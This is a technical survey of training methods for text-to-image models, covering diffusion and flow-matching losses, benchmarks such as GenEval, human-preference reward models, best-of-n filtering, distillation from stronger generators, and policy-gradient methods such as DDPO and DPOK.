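# Supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning for matching text-to-image models to user intent

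## Text-to-image models and the parts of user intent

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt and random noise into an image. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. The resulting base model draws convincing pictures, but they often miss what the user wanted. A picture may show too few wolves, put a green background behind a rabbit that was supposed to be green, or match the prompt but look ugly.

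Two kinds of further training are meant to make a model's images match user intent more closely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example images from an existing dataset. Online reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate new images, scores them, and changes the model so that high-scoring images become more likely. Both methods alter the same kind of network and need a way to tell good images from bad ones.

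### From noise to image

Most models in this literature are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. Both learn from images to which the training procedure has added noise.

The standard recipe for diffusion comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training takes a real image $x_0$, picks a random step $t$ (there were 1,000 steps in their experiments) and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in an amount that grows with $t$. By the last step almost nothing of the picture survives. The network receives the noisy mixture and predicts the noise in it. The loss, the number that training drives down, is the squared error of that prediction:

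$$L_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,\; c,\; t)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of the image remains at step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt. Ho and colleagues did not use text. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the version with a prompt as an extra input. The loss derives from a bound on the likelihood of the training images, so reducing it makes the model more likely to generate images like them. Ordinary SFT uses the same loss on a smaller, selected set of images.

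Generation reverses the noising process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes part of it. In the procedure of Ho and colleagues, the sampler also adds a little fresh noise before the next step. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed representation of the image and converts the result to pixels at the end. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, and that the best prediction under a squared error is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, of which there are very many in the early steps.

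Flow matching simplifies the path. In the form that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out for recent models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, the noisy image is a straight-line mix of picture and noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_1$ is pure noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed of travel along that line, and the loss is again a squared error:

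$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|(x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the velocity backwards in small steps, 40 by default in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the relationship between the two designs. At every moment, a suitable velocity field produces the same distribution of partly noisy images as a diffusion process, but each image moves deterministically.

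With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise (the seed) together determine the image, so images for the same prompt vary only if the seed changes. With the sampler of Ho and colleagues, the fresh noise added at each step also affects the image. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used the same seeds to compare a model before and after training, so a reader can look down a column of images and find the same park with more wolves in it. A model that gets a prompt wrong with one seed may get it right with another, which gives reinforcement learning both successes and failures to learn from.

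### Why a trained model misses the prompt

Neither loss has a term for the number of wolves. Both measure how close a prediction is to a training image across the whole picture, so a missing wolf increases the loss only over the area it would have covered. Minimising either loss also makes the model more likely to produce whatever usually accompanies a caption in the training data, which may not be what a user wants.

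Fan and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5, given the prompt "Four roses", tends to produce pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. This is hardly a mistake by the standard of the training loss, since the words presumably do accompany bottles on the web. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on this one prompt with online RL, using a model of human preferences called ImageReward as the reward. The average score rose from -0.52 to 1.12. The increase alone would be thin evidence, because the training optimized that score directly, but the new pictures do show flowers. Some people who type "Four roses" surely want the bottle, so the claim is only that most do not.

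The general cause, according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *ImageReward*, is that the pre-training data is noisy and differs from the prompts users write. They list the resulting failures as wrong numbers, attributes and relations; malformed bodies; styles that most people dislike; and harmful content. Ordinary photo captions also differ from what users ask for. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) argue that people mostly use image generators to make fiction, which cameras can't capture.

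Developers had tried to select for taste even before fine-tuning. According to *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), the team behind Stable Diffusion trained the model's first version on 600 million image-text pairs from the web whose images an automatic predictor of beauty had scored at 5 or higher out of 10. That filter may have made the base model's pictures prettier, but it did not ensure that captions matched their images, for example that an image captioned with "four" of something showed four.

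### What a program can check

A program can check some parts of a user's intent against the image: the number of objects, their colours and positions, which colour belongs to which object, and the text on a sign. Only people can judge whether the image is beautiful or its style suits the request, and they disagree with each other on both.

Much of the field tests the checkable part of user intent with *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 templated prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by a number and an object. The prompts cover six tasks: a single object, two objects, counting (from two to four), the colour of one object, the position of two objects, and attribute binding, where two objects each have a different colour. Attribute binding is hard because models swap the colours or let them leak into the background.

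GenEval first runs Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO, a large set of labelled everyday photographs. The detector draws a box and an outline around each object it recognises. GenEval accepts detections above a confidence of 0.3, except in counting, where the threshold is 0.9 because the detector otherwise reports too many doubtful boxes. The count is the number of boxes. GenEval determines position from the centres of two boxes, which must lie a minimum distance apart. For colour, it crops the object, paints the background grey, and gives the result to CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP then selects the best match among sentences that differ only in the colour word. An image passes only if every element is right. The overall score is the average pass rate over the six tasks.

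This method worked well in 2023. On 1,200 images, its verdicts matched human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 88% of the time. A plain CLIP similarity score, even with the best cut-off for each task, matched the annotators 80% of the time overall and was 22 points worse on counting. Ghosh and colleagues also reported that objects with holes cause errors in the colour check, overlapping objects of the same kind merge into one box, and the detector handles clip art badly.

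Since then the images have changed and the detector has not. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected over 23,000 human judgements on GenEval images from eight models and compared them with the automatic scores:

| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
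| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

An error of 17.7 points is large in a field where, as Kamath and colleagues note, papers often report gains of two or three. The benchmark is also close to its ceiling, since people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images when a language model first expanded the prompts. In a smaller audit in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. This audit relied on a model's judgment, and because it covered only the failures, it cannot show how many wrong images pass. Still, the detector now seems to err mostly by rejecting good images, so a model trained on its scores loses reward for some images that a person would accept.

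The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, and a vision-language model answers a separate question about every element. Human judges found that the best of the eight models got only 35.8% of these prompts entirely right. Spatial relations, actions between animals and counts were the weak areas. The old detector is still in use, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) reports results from it alongside those from newer vision-language judges.

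Liu and colleagues give partial credit during training because a plain pass or fail is a crude signal. Their reward for counting is 1 minus the counting error divided by the number of objects requested, so an image with three wolves instead of four scores 0.75, where the benchmark would give it zero. For colour and position, the model gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. For written text, the reward is 1 minus the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of zero, so a sign that reads OPFN instead of OPEN also scores 0.75.

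### What people must judge

No such rule exists for beauty or style, so researchers collect human judgements and train a reward model, a network that predicts those judgements. Three reward models recur throughout this literature, and researchers use them interchangeably even though they differ.

ImageReward came from paid annotators. For each of 8,878 prompts from real users they looked at between four and nine images, rated them for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs. Xu and colleagues trained a network on top of BLIP, an existing image-and-text model, to output one number $f$ for a prompt $T$ and an image $x$, with the loss

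$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_{\text{better}}) - f(T, x_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability. Training therefore fixes only differences between images for the same prompt. The step from -0.52 to 1.12 on "Four roses" is meaningful as a step, much less so as two separate grades. On new prompts ImageReward picked the preferred image 65.1% of the time, against 54.8% for CLIP. That sounds poor until one sees that any two of the annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time, by the count of Xu and colleagues.

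PickScore was trained on choices by people who wanted the images for themselves. Kirstain and colleagues ran a web app where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. They then fine-tuned a version of CLIP on 583,747 of these choices, made by 4,375 users. PickScore predicted held-out choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, which scores above 50% because ties earn half marks. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the margin is narrow for a test of 500 examples, and the experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, could not know what the user had wanted. The researchers also found that PickScore sometimes scores a prettier image above one that is more faithful to the prompt.

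The LAION aesthetic predictor is much simpler and applies a linear formula to CLIP's numerical summary of an image. Schuhmann fitted it to ratings from 1 to 10 of some 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photo-contest website. Some larger networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann compared how the models ranked web images by eye and preferred the linear one. As *ReNO* (2024) points out, the predictor does not take the prompt as input, so a picture of a whiskey bottle gets the same score whether the prompt is "Four roses" or "whiskey". In the Pick-a-Pic test, an aesthetic predictor built on CLIP did no better than chance at guessing which image a user would choose, perhaps because two images for the same prompt often look about equally good and users then choose for other reasons.

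GenEval does not measure beauty, and the aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, while ImageReward and PickScore combine prompt accuracy and beauty in one number. The scorers therefore do not separate what programs can check from what people must judge. If a model's PickScore rises after training, its images may match prompts more accurately or may only be prettier, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

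### Two questions inside "SFT versus RL"

Any of these scores can serve as a reward, the number that training is meant to raise. Many reward-driven methods add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of images moves away from the base model's, because training on the reward alone can raise it without improving what it was meant to measure. SFT can also use rewards. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) weights each example image by a function of its reward. Uehara and colleagues say this technically falls under reinforcement learning, but Fan and colleagues treat much the same procedure as supervised fine-tuning.

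The labels are slippery because "SFT versus RL" runs two questions together. One is where the training images come from. In offline training, someone collects them once, before the update begins; in online training, the current model keeps generating new ones as it changes. The other question is what the update does with them. Imitation makes the given images likelier, equally or by weight. A push-and-pull update makes the better images likelier and the worse ones less likely. The answers combine freely:

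| | Imitation | Push and pull |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Ordinary SFT; reward-weighted regression | Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of a preferred and a rejected image |
| **Online** | SFT or reward-weighted regression on images that the current model has just made | Policy-gradient methods such as DPOK and Flow-GRPO; DPO on new pairs |

*DPOK* compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. Both runs used the same prompts, the same reward and 20,000 images per prompt, but they differed in both the source of the images and the update rule, so either could explain a difference in the results. Liu and colleagues also ran online versions of SFT, reward-weighted regression and DPO, and such comparisons can start to separate the two effects.

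## Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of images

Offline supervised fine-tuning takes three steps. Developers collect images with their prompts, score or select them, and then train the base model on the result with the same denoising loss that pre-training used. One formula covers most versions:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\sim D}\left[\,w(x_0,c)\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\,\right]$$

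Here $D$ is the fixed dataset, $x_t$ is the noisy version of image $x_0$, and $w$ is the weight of that image. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. A filter sets the weight to 1 for the chosen images and 0 for the others, and reward-weighted regression makes it a function of the reward. No weight is negative, so a bad image can at most be excluded from training, and the loss never pushes the model away from it.

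What a model can learn from a fixed dataset depends a good deal on whether the images came from the model itself, people, or a stronger generator.

### The model's own samples, with human labels

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues set the pattern for supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of images. They wrote 2,774 prompts by combining 25 objects with six numbers, nine colours and eight backgrounds. Some prompts combined all four elements, as in "two green dogs in a city". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated up to 60 images for each prompt, 27,528 in total. Two people labelled the images, three at a time, as good or bad matches to the prompt, and skipped the hard cases.

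The labellers judged 70.4% of the colour images good and 66.9% of the background images, but only 34.4% of the counting images and 35.8% of those that combined several demands. Lee and colleagues describe the feedback as class-balanced, so these may not be raw success rates. Even so, the model was clearly worse at producing the right number of objects than the right colour.

Labels cover only the images people have seen, so the next step was a reward function $r$ that predicts the label of any image. It takes CLIP's numerical summaries of the image and the prompt and passes them through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Part of its training loss is the squared error against the human label. The other part is a task that Lee and colleagues call prompt classification. For each good image, a program writes altered prompts, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture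 of a red dog, and the network must pick out the original prompt $z_i$:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,z_i)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(r(x,z_j)/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the probabilities differ. This task provides several training signals from one label, since the network has to identify which word makes the prompt wrong. It improved the reward function's accuracy on both familiar and new prompts. When prompts contained new objects, the function's choice of image matched people's preference about 80% of the time, more often than a plain CLIP score did. Halving the number of images per prompt made the reward function worse.

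Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a reward-weighted loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{model}}}\left[-r(x,z)\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{pre}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right]$$

The first term raises the likelihood of the model's own images in proportion to their reward. It is computed over about 23,000 labelled images and 16,000 more that only the reward function had scored. The second term continues ordinary training on 625,000 web images that an aesthetic predictor had rated highly, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Because $\log p_\theta$ is hard to compute for a diffusion model, the denoising loss stands in for it.

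Nine raters compared the fine-tuned model with the original on each of 120 prompts. Half of the prompts named objects absent from the labelled data: bears, tigers, rabbits, roses and wolves. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine raters judged that the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. Among the prompts with familiar objects, the fine-tuned model improved most on counting, where it received 69.4% of the votes and the original received 11.7%.

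Image quality fell slightly. By the same seven-vote standard, the original model won 15% of the quality comparisons and the fine-tuned model 10%. Some of the new images were oversaturated or no longer looked like photographs, some repeated objects, and some prompts gave less varied results. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar images had received good labels. This is plausible because the labellers judged only the match to the prompt, so an oversaturated image of a green dog could still get a good label if the prompt asked for a green dog.

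The extra data greatly reduced the damage to image quality. Lee and colleagues measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The original model had an FID of 13.97. Training on the labelled images alone raised it to 26.59. Adding the unlabelled samples brought it down to 21.02, and adding the web images brought it to 16.76. The average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with the labelled images alone and to 0.79 in both of the other runs, so the web images improved quality with no measured loss of prompt accuracy.

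The result least favorable to fine-tuning came from selecting among the original model's images. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and showed raters the four with the highest reward. By the seven-vote standard, these beat four random images on prompt matching in 46% of comparisons, and image quality did not fall. The fine-tuned model beat the selected images on prompt matching, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3% to 20%. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning was evidently available from the original model by generating four times as many images as needed and keeping those with the highest reward.

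### Best-of-n filtering

Developers can also do that selection once, during training. In best-of-n filtering, a form of rejection sampling, the base model generates $n$ images for each prompt, and developers keep the one with the highest reward. They then train the model on the selected images with the ordinary loss.

A little algebra shows what this can achieve. Let $p_0(x \mid c)$ be the base model's distribution of images for prompt $c$. A network that fitted its own weighted samples perfectly would generate from

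$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{w(x,c)\,p_0(x \mid c)}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the base model draws the right number of wolves a third of the time, and that the reward averages 0.8 for those images and 0.2 for the rest. With the reward as the weight, the fine-tuned model would be right two thirds of the time. Best-of-n is more aggressive. If the reward reliably tells right from wrong, at least one of eight samples is right with probability $1-(2/3)^8$, or 96%, and an ideal student would reach that rate with a single sample. But if the base model never draws the right number, $p_0$ is zero for every correct image and no choice of weights helps. Best-of-n even does some harm there, because it always keeps something, and what it keeps is the least bad of the wrong images.

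*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) connects this filtering to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n keeps an image with probability $F^{\,n-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the base model's samples that have a lower reward. With $n=4$, a median image is kept one time in eight and an image at the 90th percentile about 73% of the time. The kept images follow exactly the distribution that maximises a reshaped reward, which rises with the original one, minus a KL penalty for departing from the base model. Filtering therefore imposes a KL penalty implicitly, and the penalty weakens as $n$ grows. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) derives reward-weighted losses from the same trade-off between reward and KL penalty, which gives some theoretical support to the family of losses that Lee and colleagues had borrowed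 from work on language models.

The method also works in practice. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with VQAScore, an automatic score for how well an image fits its prompt, as the reward. They kept the best 10 of every 100 samples on GenAI-Bench prompts, and the average score on those prompts rose from 66.9 to 70.5 out of 100. On the validation prompts of a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, which they did not train on in this run, it rose from 69.2 to 75.7. The improvement therefore carries over to new prompts, but they used VQAScore both to select the training images and to evaluate the results, so part of the improvement may reflect biases specific to VQAScore.

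A variation did slightly better. It scores the finished image as before but trains the model on the partly denoised version that led to it. At generation time, the fine-tuned model runs the early steps and the base model runs the rest. The best results, 71.9 and 76.1, came when the fine-tuned model ran the first three quarters of the steps. Fine-tuning the late steps instead did much worse. Anil and colleagues' explanation is that an early, noisy state gives less information about the final reward, but the network has a simpler function to learn there. The result also fits the common observation that early steps settle the layout of an image and late steps its detail.

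In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured how often a base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, already draws a correct image. They generated 32 images for each of the 553 GenEval prompts and counted an image as correct only if every element was right and the number of objects was exact.

| Skill | Chance that one image is correct | Chance that at least one of 32 is correct |
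|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 |

A filter would find a correct image for almost every counting prompt, at least within GenEval's range of two to four objects. It would find none for 31 of the 100 position prompts, including ordinary ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella", and even 128 samples per prompt produced a correct image for only 89% of them. Some prompts failed with every seed. For "a brown orange", the base model always drew an orange-colored one.

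These ceilings apply to each prompt separately, but a single network serves all prompts, so training on correct images for some prompts may improve results on others. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect on colour prompts for animals and flowers missing from the labelled data. The fine-tuned model received 57.2% of the votes for prompt matching on these, almost the same as the 58.9% it received for familiar objects. But preference votes don't measure whether it had begun to solve prompts that the original model never solved.

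### Pictures that people made or chose

Photographs and artworks do not come from $p_0$, so the ceiling does not apply to them. They also look better than generated images. *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues for synthetic data but concedes that even the most advanced generators fall short of real images in qualities such as texture and lighting. Human-made pictures are therefore a natural choice for improving image quality. Lee and colleagues used web images for this purpose in their second loss term, and other developers fine-tune on small sets of images hand-picked for beauty.

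Real photographs are less useful for teaching counts, colours and layouts. A photograph of exactly eight red apples is rare, and the background of a real scene usually contains things that its caption leaves out, which makes it harder for the model to learn which words go with which objects. Captions also omit whatever people take for granted. In *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025) give the example of broccoli, whose colour captions seldom mention. Models therefore learn that broccoli is green and often draw it green even when the prompt asks for yellow. The base model has already seen many millions of captioned pictures with these gaps, and a few thousand more like them are unlikely to help.

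### Images from a stronger model

A stronger model can generate images that the training set lacks. This approach became popular in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o began to generate images that followed prompts unusually well. Most of the models trained this way are unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3-o*, pre-trained such a model on tens of millions of images and found that it still struggled with complex human gestures, common objects, landmarks and simple written text. They had GPT-4o produce roughly 10,000 pairs of prompts and images for each weakness. They then added pairs from prompts chosen to improve the look of the images, bringing the set to about 60,000 pairs, and released it as BLIP3o-60k. After fine-tuning on this set, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.84 on GenEval and the 4-billion-parameter model scored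 0.81. They write that the 60,000 pairs brought immediate gains, and that the model learned more effectively from AI-generated images than from real ones. However, they report no GenEval score from just before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much this step contributed to the 0.84.

Xie and colleagues supply the missing comparison on a different model, Harmon, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on several datasets and tested it on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts. Both scores are out of 100:

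| Fine-tuning data | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Images from the generator Midjourney | 74.8 | 80.9 |
| BLIP3o-60k | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| BLIP3o-60k without the GenEval-like pairs | 80.9 | 85.2 |

The last row addresses the criticism that some of the dataset's prompts follow GenEval's templates, which Xie and colleagues call template leakage. Removing the pairs with these prompts lowers the GenEval score by about four points, a third of the total gain, and leaves the DPG-Bench score unchanged. Leakage therefore explains only part of the improvement, and gains of eight points on GenEval and four on DPG-Bench remain.

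This happens because the model trained on the kind of sentence that GenEval uses as prompts. It does not require copying test images, since GenEval has no reference images. Users who write such prompts benefit, but the benchmark score overstates how well the model handles other wording.

Midjourney also makes attractive images, but training on them hardly changed either score, and denser captions did not help. Xie and colleagues got better results from the same images by replacing the captions. Their method, RECA, gives the model its own internal summary of an image, taken from the part of the network that interprets images, and trains it to reconstruct the image from that summary. The GenEval score rose to 85.7. RECA still imitates a fixed set of images, so the images had contained useful information that the captions left out. The exception was counting, which rose only from 68.7 to 71.4,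 while position rose from 44.9 to 75.7.

Echo-4o-Image, with about 180,000 images, is the largest of the three GPT-4o datasets discussed here. Ye and colleagues designed it to supply what photographs lack. Some 38,000 images show things like a white banana or a cube-shaped football, and 68,000 follow templates that combine colours, positions, counts and sizes. The remaining 73,000 are for training the model to combine several reference images. When GPT-4o's image didn't match the prompt, Ye and colleagues kept the image and corrected the text. If the prompt was for four watches but the image showed three, they changed the number in the text to three.

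They used the set to fine-tune Bagel, an open unified model, and called the result Echo-4o. The GenEval scores by skill, with GPT-4o's own for comparison, were:

| Skill | Bagel before | After (Echo-4o) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Colours | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
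| Attribute binding | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The student scores higher than its teacher. This may be partly because the corrected captions keep it from learning the teacher's mistakes. Another likely reason is that plain pictures of a few objects suit GenEval's detector. Resemblance to the test is a concern here too. A typical training prompt asks for "an orange television, a green bow, and a yellow screwdriver", and GenEval also has the television and the bow. On DPG-Bench the score rose by only one point, from 85.1 to 86.1, and the attribute score fell from 91.3 to 89.7.

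Ye and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval++, with 280 prompts and the language model GPT-4.1 as the judge. Bagel's score rose from 0.371 to 0.679, still below GPT-4o's 0.739. The improvement is large, even if discounted somewhat because the same team designed the training prompts and the test. Under the same training settings, an older dataset of GPT-4o images, ShareGPT-4o-Image, raised Bagel's GenEval score only from 0.820 to 0.838. Ye and colleagues attribute this to its prompts, many of which came from a collection that already paired them with real photographs. Together with the Midjourney result, this suggests that a stronger generator helps with composition mainly when its prompts are well chosen.

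Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's images can teach a model to draw things that the base model doesn't. The target is the teacher's distribution, which may give substantial probability to images the student has never produced. For example, a model that always draws oranges as orange can learn from a picture of a brown one. A model that trains on its own samples uses the same denoising loss, but its target is only a reweighted version of the base model's distribution $p_0$, so it can only imitate what the base model already draws.

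The teacher model also limits how much fine-tuning can improve the student. On the GenEval++ prompts that ask for a number of one kind of object, GPT-4o scored 0.675 and Bagel 0.600, so Bagel had little to gain from learning from GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, Bagel scored 0.575, a difference of one prompt in 40. On prompts with several different counts, GPT-4o led by 0.850 to 0.375, and fine-tuning raised Bagel's score to 0.625. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger teacher to use.

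## Online reinforcement learning on newly generated images

Online reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score images, because the model generates its own training images. The update is the hard part because the reward scores only the finished image. The network ran many times to produce that image, and the reward does not show which runs determined a given detail, such as the number of wolves.

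### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The usual solution treats image generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of making decisions in sequence. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues) and independent work by Fan and colleagues both did this in the same way in May 2023. The state at step $t$ consists of the prompt $c$, the step number and the partly noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The policy, which gives each possible action its probability, is the sampler's own distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$. An episode begins with a prompt and pure noise and ends with a finished image $x_0$. The reward is $r(x_0, c)$ at the last step and zero at every other step, because existing reward models score finished images and a half-denoised image is too ambiguous to score reliably.

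This description makes the probabilities easier to calculate. The probability that a diffusion model generates a particular image is intractable, since it is a sum over every path from noise to that image. But in the sampler of Ho and colleagues, each step draws from a Gaussian, a bell curve whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and whose spread $\sigma_t$ is fixed in advance, so the step's exact probability density is easy to calculate. Reward-weighted regression treats the whole image as one action and relies only on the denoising loss, which is why Black and colleagues say that it optimizes the reward only very approximately.

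### The gradient of the expected reward

Let $x_{0:T}$ be the whole path from pure noise $x_T$ to finished image $x_0$. Training should raise the average reward over the paths that the model produces:

$$J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, r(x_0, c)\, dx_{0:T}$$

The network's weights $\theta$ affect only the probability of a path, since the reward of a given image is the same whatever the weights are. The gradient is therefore $\int \nabla_\theta p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, r(x_0,c)\, dx_{0:T}$. In this form nobody can estimate it by generating images, because it is no longer an average over the model's samples. The identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$ makes it one again:

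$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0,c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\right]$$

The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probabilities of all its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the term for the starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on $\theta$. What remains is the policy gradient:

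$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0,c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\right]$$

The model generates images and records the steps. The gradient of each step's log-probability is then weighted by the reward of the resulting image. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, so any program that returns a number can supply it. In one experiment, Black and colleagues used the image's JPEG file size as the reward. Captions rarely mention file size, so users can't ask for it in a prompt.

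For a Gaussian step, the formula has a simple reading. The sampler computes $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the random noise that it drew, and the gradient of the log-probability works out as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_t}\cdot\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(x_t, c)$$

Suppose the noise at some step pushed the picture towards a fourth wolf, and the finished image scored well. The update moves the mean in the direction of that push, so the network later makes the same change without that noise.

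If all rewards are positive, this formula makes every sampled path more likely, even the bad ones, though it raises the good ones more. Subtracting an average reward from each reward fixes this. The difference is called the advantage. Images that score below the average now get a negative weight, so the update pushes the model away from them, which imitation does not do. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of $\nabla \log p$ zero.

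Online reinforcement learning is still closely related to imitation. If the exact log-probability of an image were available, the first update of reward-weighted regression on the base model's samples would equal the first policy-gradient update. Later updates differ because offline training keeps averaging over the base model's images, while online training averages over images from the current model.

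The derivation also shows why the steps must be random. When $\sigma_t$ is zero, the distribution collapses to a single point, the factor $\epsilon/\sigma_t$ is undefined, and the update has no random variation to reinforce. A random seed does not replace this variation, because the seed's distribution dropped out of the gradient.

Another way to use a reward is to differentiate it and pass the gradient back through the entire chain of steps. Fan and colleagues decided against this because it takes a lot of memory and can become numerically unstable when the chain is long. It also requires a reward with a useful gradient, which a count of detected boxes lacks.

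### DDPO and DPOK

Fan and Lee had already applied a policy gradient to diffusion models earlier in 2023, on small image sets such as CIFAR. They had a different aim, and their reward came from a second network that distinguished generated images from real ones. In May 2023, two methods applied policy gradients to Stable Diffusion with rewards that reflect what a user wants: denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), by Black and colleagues, and DPOK, by Fan and colleagues.

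Both repeat the loop of generating, scoring and updating. The policy gradient is an average over images from the current model, so in the loop's basic form, each update strictly requires new images. This is wasteful because generating each image takes dozens of runs of a large network. Researchers would therefore like to make several updates from each batch.

Importance sampling allows this. It multiplies each step's contribution by a ratio that corrects for the change in the model:

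$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights that generated the batch. A step that the updated model would take 1.1 times as readily counts 1.1 times as much. The correction becomes unreliable once the two models differ a lot, since a few steps with huge ratios then dominate the average. DDPO therefore adopts clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPOK offers it as an option. With the advantage $A$, the quantity to maximise for each step is

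$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the objective for a step in generating an above-average image rises with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that, so making the step even more likely doesn't increase the objective. For a below-average image, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so there is still a gradient to correct the error.

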